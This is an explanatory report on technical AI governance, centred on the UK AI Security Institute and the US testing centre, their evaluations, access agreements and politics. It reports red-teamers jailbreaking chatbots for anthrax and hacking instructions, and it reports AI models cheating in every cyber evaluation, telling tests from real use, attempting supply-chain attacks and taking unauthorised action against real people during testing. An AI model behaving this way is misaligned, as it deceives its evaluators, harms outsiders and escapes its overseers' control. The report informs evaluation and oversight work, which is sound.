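# Where technical AI governance research is done, and how the institution shapes the work

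## What is technical AI governance, and what kinds of organisation do it?

Technical AI governance is technical analysis and tool-building that helps people govern artificial intelligence (AI). A government that wants to know whether a new AI model could help someone build a biological weapon needs a test for that ability. States that agree to limit the use of AI chips need a way to check where the chips are and what they compute. Researchers in government institutes, regulators, think tanks, nonprofits and universities build these tests and checks, and advise the officials who rely on them.

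*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition of the field, "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" here covers mathematics, the physical sciences, engineering and related fields. "AI governance" means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Soder and Wei still used almost the same definition in *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, for the meeting they organised in July 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in AI research.

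Reuel and colleagues give the field three purposes. It can identify where governments need to act. Someone who follows progress in AI video generation, for example, can predict a rise in deepfakes. It can also inform a choice between policies, since technical details may determine whether a duty to register models works better than a duty to disclose information about them, or whether approval in advance works better than penalties afterwards. Finally, it can improve the options by supplying tools that make a rule enforceable. If outsiders could test a model reliably through its ordinary interface, auditors could check far more companies against a safety requirement. Similar tools exist in finance, where banks use software to comply with regulation and supervisors use it to monitor the banks.

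### Capacities and targets

The same paper sorts the field's open problems into a grid. The rows are capacities, the things that people who govern AI need to be able to do: assess systems, gain access to them, verify claims about them, secure them against theft and tampering, turn principles into workable requirements (operationalisation), and monitor the wider ecosystem of AI development and use. The columns are targets: data, compute (the chips and other computing resources), models and algorithms, and deployment. Operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring each span all four columns, while the other capacities have a separate cell for each target. The grid contains more than ninety example research questions.

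For models, the task of assessment is to make evaluations reliable. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of hacking exercises or repeated attempts to coax dangerous instructions out of it. When a model fails a hacking exercise, a different prompt might still have brought out the skill, so the result sets only a lower bound on the model's abilities. Reliable evaluation has become harder since 2024. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the scientific review of that name, reports that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. A score can also be less precise than it looks. FAR.AI's *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), an account of a Washington conference by the research nonprofit that organised it, describes a talk in which Anka Reuel examined a reported accuracy of 90%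 for an AI agent that screens people for benefits. Once Reuel allowed for uncertainty, the true figure could lie between 72% and 100%.

The next row covers access, because nobody can test a model without it. An outsider with black-box access can send prompts and read the answers, and one with white-box access can also inspect the model's internal workings. Developers worry that deeper access will expose trade secrets or make the model easier to steal, and researchers do not yet understand well which kinds of audit need which kind of access. One proposal is to run an evaluator's tests inside a sealed part of a chip, so that the evaluator gets the results without seeing the model. The timing of access matters as much as its depth, because with pre-deployment access, meaning access before public release, developers can still respond to a bad result by delaying the release or changing the safeguards.

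Verifying compute includes finding out where a chip is. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but officials cannot see where a chip goes after it leaves the country. A trusted server could send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second puts the chip at most about 150 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow the area further. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues listed locating chips accurately as an unsolved problem. FAR.AI reports that by March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had almost unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, a bill based on location verification.

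Knowing what a chip computes is harder, because an auditor who repeats a calculation may get slightly different numbers, and a cheat can hide information in the difference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes one solution in its *Summary* (2026). MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya showed that most of this apparent randomness comes from how a developer arranges its hardware and software. An auditor who knows that arrangement can reproduce a model's output exactly, even on different hardware. The work won a best-paper award at the 2026 ICML workshop.

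The fourth example, model security, concerns the theft of model weights. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Defenders have to guard against hackers, insiders, and people who try to reconstruct a model by sending it large numbers of queries.

Security work in technical AI governance is close to AI safety research, but the two fields differ in purpose. Safety researchers try to make AI systems themselves safer, while technical AI governance supplies what people need to make and enforce decisions about those systems. Reuel and colleagues caution that many of the tools in their catalogue are hypothetical. Some tools conflict with each other, since wide access to a model makes it harder to secure, and some could be abused. For example, a mechanism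 that reports what a chip is doing could help a state spy on the chip's owner. They add that solving every problem on their list would still not solve AI governance, because much of it depends on political questions, such as which countries have a say.

### Compute thresholds and frontier developers

Lawmakers need a way to identify the models that deserve attention, and so far they have mostly used a compute threshold, set as a number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach the Californian threshold, and a hundred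 thousand such chips at full speed would take about twelve days.

"Frontier developer" ordinarily means a company that trains the most capable AI models. The Californian law defines it as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have heavier duties. The law's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, so a company can give outside testers an unreleased model without triggering the publication duties that come with a release, though the law does not require it to. Large developers must publish their approach to outside assessment and, at release, how far outside evaluators took part.

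A threshold's usefulness depends on how well the regulator can detect who has crossed it. MIRI's Robi Rahman simulated training spread over many small groups of chips, each too small to trigger monitoring. MIRI reports that, in those simulations, a developer could pass 10^26 operations with less than $4 billion of hardware. Most companies would find that price unattractive, but a state or a very rich firm with a reason to hide its training could afford it.

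### The shortage of technical people

The argument that governing bodies need their own technical staff predates the current laws. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) proposed in-house technical capacity for AI governance institutions, partly because a body that cannot check technical claims may hand influence over its decisions to others. Three years later, *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, gave an early full statement of the shortage of technical capacity.

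They read major policy documents from the EU, the United States and China and compared what the texts required with what researchers could then do. The mismatches were wide. The AI Act obliges developers to notify the European Commission when a model passes the compute threshold, yet no method existed for checking whether someone was training a large model. Both the EU and the United States called for tests of dangerous capabilities, and for many risks nobody had written the tests. (The American document, an executive order of 2023, is no longer in force: President Trump revoked it in January 2025.)

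The second half of the paper is about governments' need for people with technical expertise. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while more than 65% went to companies and more than 25% stayed in universities. These figures come from a 2017 publication, well before the present boom, and Reuel and colleagues admit that there was little empirical evidence on how ready governments were. Their case rests more on what goes wrong without expertise. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, and the agency classed it as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny before the crashes it contributed to. Regulators can hand some of the work to private auditors and standards bodies, but in 2024 few auditors were equipped for it, and standards bodies draw most of their experts from the industry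 that the standards will bind.

Two years later, *Technical governance*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, made much the same complaint. It reports more open roles than qualified people, and lower pay than in industry. 80,000 Hours wants its readers to take these jobs, so it has some reason to stress the demand.

### The settings

*Open Problems* has 33 authors, and their affiliations show the range of organisations the field draws on. They include academics at Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; staff of think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security in Washington and interface in Berlin; and researchers at nonprofits such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. A few work at companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, and one is independent. Several list two employers of different kinds.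 None lists a government affiliation, though governments would use many of the field's tools.

Governments have since become more visible among the researchers. The programme of a workshop at EurIPS (2025), a European machine-learning conference, lists speakers from the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. The table simplifies the main settings, and organisations often fit more than one. For example, most think tanks are also nonprofits, and differ from the research nonprofits mainly in writing for officials.

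| Setting | Main funder | Legal powers | Typical output | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute (AISI; the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre) | Taxpayers, through a ministry or department | Usually none over developers | Model evaluations, testing tools | Ministers, security agencies, developers |
| Regulator (EU AI Office) | Taxpayers | Can demand information and impose penalties | Guidance, enforcement decisions | Companies under its law |
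| Think tank (interface) | Foundations, government contracts | None | Policy reports, briefings | Officials and legislators |
| Research nonprofit (MIRI, Apollo Research) | Philanthropic donors | None | Technical papers, evaluations | Developers, researchers, policymakers |
| University group (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) | Universities, research grants | None | Academic papers, trained graduates | Other researchers |
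| Workshop (at ICML) | Conference fees, volunteers' time | None | Short papers, talks | Machine-learning researchers |

Frontier developers also employ such researchers, in teams that evaluate models, protect their weights and write safety policies. These teams see a model before anyone else, and their decisions shape what their employers tell regulators. This report focuses on work done outside the developers, by people who can check a company's claims without working for it.

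### What to compare, and how to observe it

The settings differ in what they study, what they publish, whom they employ and how much of their work reaches policy. What they study is the easiest to observe, because many organisations publish a research agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, opens with risk assessment and goes on to the design of trustworthy systems. Finished papers are a better guide than an agenda. All six papers that MIRI took to the 2026 ICML workshop deal with how states could restrict AI or verify restrictions, and none is an evaluation of a model. Government institutes appear to have focused on evaluations, since interface's *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a policy summary of the longer paper, urged AI safety institutes and the AI Office to do other in-house research as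 well.

The evidence about publication is more uneven. Outsiders can see papers, delays and blacked-out passages, but they usually can't detect a result that an organisation never releases. Some laws make withheld material easier to identify. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a safety document to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as security and trade secrets permit. But the same law exempts reports of serious incidents from California's public-records act, so officials can read reports that a university researcher has no right to see.

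Job advertisements, pay scales, staff lists and surveys of graduates show whom a setting can hire, and career histories show whom it keeps. Policy uptake, the use of a research result in a law, rule, standard, official decision or company commitment, is the hardest of the four to establish. Possible evidence includes citations in official documents, testimony to legislators, or a number from a paper that later appears in a statute. But 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* warns that even after a policy passes, it is usually hard to know whether a given piece of research made a difference. Its own success story has this problem. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, began to study AI export controls in 2019 and later testified to Congress about controls on hardware, and their founding director became an adviser to the president.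 This is good evidence that they had access to decision-makers, but it doesn't show whether the United States would have restricted chip exports without them.

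## What do government AI safety institutes research, and what does being part of the state let them do?

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests and studies advanced AI, usually without power to make rules. Britain set up the first one in 2023. It is now called the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and is still among the largest. AISI uses the state's money, computers and security contacts to examine models that it does not own and cannot demand to see.

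### From taskforce to Cabinet Office

The idea for the institute came from a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the company heads, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government's Foundation Model Taskforce did the early work. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, according to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*. Burnikell was the taskforce's head of safety and is now the institute's chief strategy officer.

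By February 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute had hired 23 new researchers and begun testing models before their release. Its technical team had more than 30 people that May, according to progress reports on its blog. Two years later the team had over 100, according to the annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to which the institute then belonged. The institute gives its budget as £66 million a year, and it has priority use of public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, was to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of the UK institute's annual budget.

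In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, according to the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. In August Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to establish AISI, became its director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His predecessor, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. Jade Leung, who had been both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time posts at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung's two roles had given AISI direct access to the Prime Minister. But because AISI is part of the government, ministers also decide which department it belongs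 to and what its remit is.

### The research agenda

The AI Security Institute lists seven areas as examples of its research. Two concern people who use a model to do harm. Cyber misuse research examines how much a model helps an attacker, and safeguards research examines how well the developer's protections prevent misuse. Three concern models that act against their developers' wishes. Alignment researchers study how reliably a system behaves as intended, control researchers look for ways to supervise one that may not, and autonomy researchers test whether models can copy themselves, do AI research unaided or manipulate people. The other two are human influence, which covers effects on people's views, and societal resilience, which covers the adoption of AI in critical sectors.

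The agenda that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in May 2025 includes crime as well as chemical and biological risks. AISI said it could not publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates in tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute's testers also found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined. For certain kinds of harmful request, however, the expert work needed to get past the safeguards differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

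Being part of the state gives AISI several things that an outside group would struggle to get. Some of its staff come from the intelligence agencies, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their networks. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes exercises and briefings that AISI has run to help departments and national-security partners plan for new AI abilities. AISI can also make agreements with other governments, as it did with Australia in May 2026. It pays for research elsewhere through its Alignment Project, a fund with several partners that had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects by February 2026.

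### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". He said in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. He also announced a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and partnerships with the security services and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

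Some observers thought the priorities were changing too. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where AI Now sees serious risks. Later in 2025 Beaumont, until then GCHQ's chief AI officer, became AISI's interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* took the appointment as a sign that AISI's focus on national security was now firm.

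AISI's own publications can be used to check both accounts. Its first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the abilities of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) and the strength of safeguards. That August it began work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting, with a focus on loss of control. No post from 2024 deals mainly with bias or free speech, which supports Kyle's account on this point.

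Work on loss of control also continued after the change. A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* still named the possibility that developers lose control of highly intelligent systems. In May 2025, the institute's *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* set out a programme on that danger. The clearest addition is work on crime, with later posts on AI-generated child abuse images and fraud.

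Cyber research has also grown, though the new name probably explains little of the growth. The word "cyber" appears in none of the blog's titles from 2024 or 2025, and in ten from the first ten months of 2026. By then the institute had used its new name for a year, and the models had become much better at hacking. AISI's private work could look different, but outsiders cannot count it.

### One evaluation, from access to publication

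AISI's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how an evaluation proceeds. AISI first needs access to the model, which depends on the developer's consent. The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI, and Google DeepMind has a research agreement with AISI. Anthropic had decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

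The testers then gave the model two kinds of exercise. Narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). A cyber range is a simulated network with deliberate flaws, in which the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The range called "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). A month later, a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI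 tests*).

These scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that completes one might still fail against a well-protected company. But a low score may only reflect a limit on computing power, since AISI has found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more. In July 2026 it also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

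Other staff attack AI models' safeguards. The New York Times watched four of them try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused at first, but eventually complied after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest model.

AISI gives such results to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. AISI also shares findings with national-security partners and other governments, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It published its main results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, but it shares much of its other research only with certain agencies and companies.

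AISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained in Parliament that AISI's pre-release analysis of AI models had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images.

Testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm, so a body that tests them also has to contain them. AISI faced this problem despite being part of the government. In August 2026 it discovered that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It published an incident report, tightened the security of its test systems and later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services it relies on.

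### Two in-house studies

AISI also answers broader questions that no single developer has to settle, such as how long defenders have before a new hacking ability becomes available to everyone. The developer of a closed model can monitor users and shut out those who misuse it, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Defenders with access to the best closed models have some time to prepare before open-weight models gain the same abilities.

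The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the delay by comparing the release dates of two Chinese open-weight models with those of the closed models whose scores they matched. The institute gave the models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which covered four levels of difficulty, and ran them ten times on a cyber range called The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. On the range it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. It therefore lagged by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models the institute had tested through most of 2025.

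The trend is less certain than it looks from these figures. The 2025 figures come from internal tests, so outsiders cannot check them. The second open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the range it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. The best closed models also improved sharply in April 2026, and open models had yet to match that improvement, so the lag could widen again.

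The low cost of running these models is another reason for defenders to hurry. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used the results to support the NCSC's advice that organisations should strengthen their basic defences now.

The persuasion study is closer to social science. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to change the person's mind on one of 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. According to the AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI staff worked on the study with colleagues from Oxford, the London School of Economics,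 Stanford and MIT, and it appeared in *Science*.

How developers trained and instructed a model affected its persuasiveness more than its size or its access to personal details about the user, the two factors many people had feared would matter most. Extra training for persuasion raised the model's persuasive effect by up to 51%, and a better prompt raised it by up to 27%. These methods worked largely by getting the model to include more information in the conversation, and where they made it more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate.

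This result matters for the compute thresholds lawmakers rely on, because a rule that applies only to models with very large training runs could miss a smaller model tuned to persuade. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a survey, so the experiments cannot show how many people would choose to discuss politics with such a chatbot.

### Inspect

The institute's most widely shared product is Inspect, a free, open-source framework for testing language models, which it released in April 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a way to score the answers. The procedure can include several rounds of conversation and tools such as a command line, and a second model can do the scoring. Inspect runs the test and records each step, and the tester can repeat the test on a different model with little extra work.

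AISI has since added to the framework. In November 2024 it published dozens of ready-made evaluations, and in 2025 it published a toolkit for running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate them from other systems. A later tool, Inspect Scout, helps testers search the long transcripts that agents produce. Another, ControlArena, is for experiments on supervising models that may be working against their users.

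Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. Beaumont also counts companies and academics among the users of AISI's tools, but neither source gives numbers. Shared software makes it easier for one group to repeat another's test, and it gives AISI some influence over how others measure AI that does not depend on early access to anyone's model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard tool of a British AI testing industry if the government keeps paying for it.

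### Access without legal power

Early access was the part of AISI's work that failed in September 2026. According to The New York Times, AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and its researchers do not learn how the top models are trained. AISI says it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but the companies still decide how much to show it.

For almost three years they had usually agreed. As late as June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and its sister model, Fable, before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That same month, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users.

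On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public reason, though it had announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. OpenAI was still cooperating with AISI at that point, and the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

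On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. One senior official also argued that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report the next day. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request covered Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September.

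The administration reversed the request in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, cited an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again give AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days of lost access, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI's access had been incomplete for almost six weeks, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1.

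AISI kept working in the meantime. On 28 September it published new results showing that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Like anyone else, AISI can test a model once it is on sale, but by then it is too late to influence the release.

Commentators disagreed about how lasting the damage was. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, had already argued after the Mythos 5.1 release that no serious British AI strategy would rely on AISI for more than two years. His reason was that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, worried about the precedent and pointed out that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory.

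A British law of that kind could bind companies that sell in Britain but not the White House. The October reversal made developers free to cooperate again, but it gave AISI no right to a model. AISI therefore still needs the company's consent and, in practice, the US government's.

### Other institutes and their network

Most other national institutes are smaller and do a different mix of work. Japan's, which opened in February 2024 inside a government information-technology agency, has mainly coordinated ministries and written guidance, including on evaluation and red-teaming (simulated attacks on a model). Singapore's is based at Nanyang Technological University. It does its own research and also convened the researchers who wrote the Singapore Consensus. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state electronics laboratory, so it also had research staff nearby from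 the start.

The Canadian and Indian institutes rely more on scientists outside the institutes. Canada's started in 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. Part of the money goes to university researchers through the research organisation CIFAR, and government scientists at the National Research Council do other projects. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub that would distribute work among universities and other partners, so its output depends on them. Singapore, South Korea and Canada produce original research, as Britain does, while Japan has contributed more through guidance.

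Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link these bodies in a network. In July 2025 its members published a joint test of AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Joint testing matters because small differences in set-up or in the language of a prompt can change a result.

By the end of 2025 the group had dropped "safety" from its name, as AISI had, and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice in evaluation. That month AISI and the American centre also published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that a new Chinese model was well behind the leading American ones. Two months later the White House made its request. The Next Web suggested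 that one reason for American suspicion was that a British-led network that depends on early access to American models could look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

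## What happened to the US testing centre when its political direction changed?

AISI's American counterpart began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its main task is still testing AI models for the Commerce Department, but the Trump administration has changed the centre's leadership and cut back its publications. The centre's officials now reportedly answer to the White House.

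### The US AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so the institute depended on voluntary agreements from the start. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, promising the institute access to their major new models before and after release.

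In November and December 2024, the institute and AISI published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. The institute also wrote guidance for developers on how to evaluate and reduce the risks of advanced models. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, days before President Trump returned to office.

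### CAISI and its evaluations of Chinese models

In June 2025 the Commerce Department re-established the institute as CAISI and kept it inside NIST. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the new name as part of a shift in emphasis from safety to standards and innovation.

The centre also began publishing evaluations of Chinese models. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study these models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", and to publish the results "as appropriate". The first large evaluation, in September 2025, covered several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American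 models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones.

Two further evaluations measured how far China was behind. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but it trailed the leading American models. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months.

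The Commerce Department also promotes American industry, so a finding that American products are better needs an outside check. AISI's study of open-weight models is a partial check, since it used different tests and also placed DeepSeek V4 Pro well behind the leading American models.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the centre got a new director, Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic. He was removed after four days. Unnamed sources told The Washington Post that officials had pushed him out because of his past at Anthropic, according to Syzov's *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the American coverage. Their explanation is plausible, because the administration was in open conflict with the company. Earlier that year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let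 the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

His successor, Chris Fall, had a more conventional government career. Fall had worked at the Office of Naval Research, run the Department of Energy's Office of Science, and spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). He came to CAISI from a job advising the deputy commerce secretary.

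The testing programme was growing at this point. In early May CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. According to NIST, the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit his instructions and the AI Action Plan.

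The department then took the announcement down. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that the link first led to an error message and later to the centre's home page. The reason for the removal is unclear, and a member of Congress was still asking for an explanation in August.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting head only three weeks after becoming director of NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but the post was still vacant in early November, almost sixteen weeks later.

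### The June order and the halt to public reports

Between the two departures, the White House reorganised how the government tests AI. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models before a wider release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) gives the period as up to 30 days. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Participation is voluntary, as it was under the centre's own agreements.

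The order gave much of the new work to other agencies. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. Those agencies also decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The evidence for this move towards secrecy in cyber testing is the text of the order itself.

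The halt to CAISI's own reports is less well documented. On 9 June The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order; Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. His White House office later asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI. The stated worry was that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with the rest of the government. Some officials complained that the order had assigned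 CAISI's existing work to a new group.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded to the report on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), he supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek lets developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

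The halt was not complete. In late July the centre and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, after the testers gave it initial access to the network. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in six. The testers also set 41 tasks that required a model to turn a software flaw into a working attack. The leading American models achieved full control in 20 of them and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder.

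The Kimi K3 report shows that the centre could still publish detailed results on hacking, the subject that had supposedly made publication too risky. But the report was about a Chinese model, with scores for American models included only as a comparison, and its co-author was a foreign government body that could publish by itself. The joint reports of 2024 had been about American models that the two institutes had tested before release. The pause may therefore have applied mainly to American models, though no public document sets out its scope.

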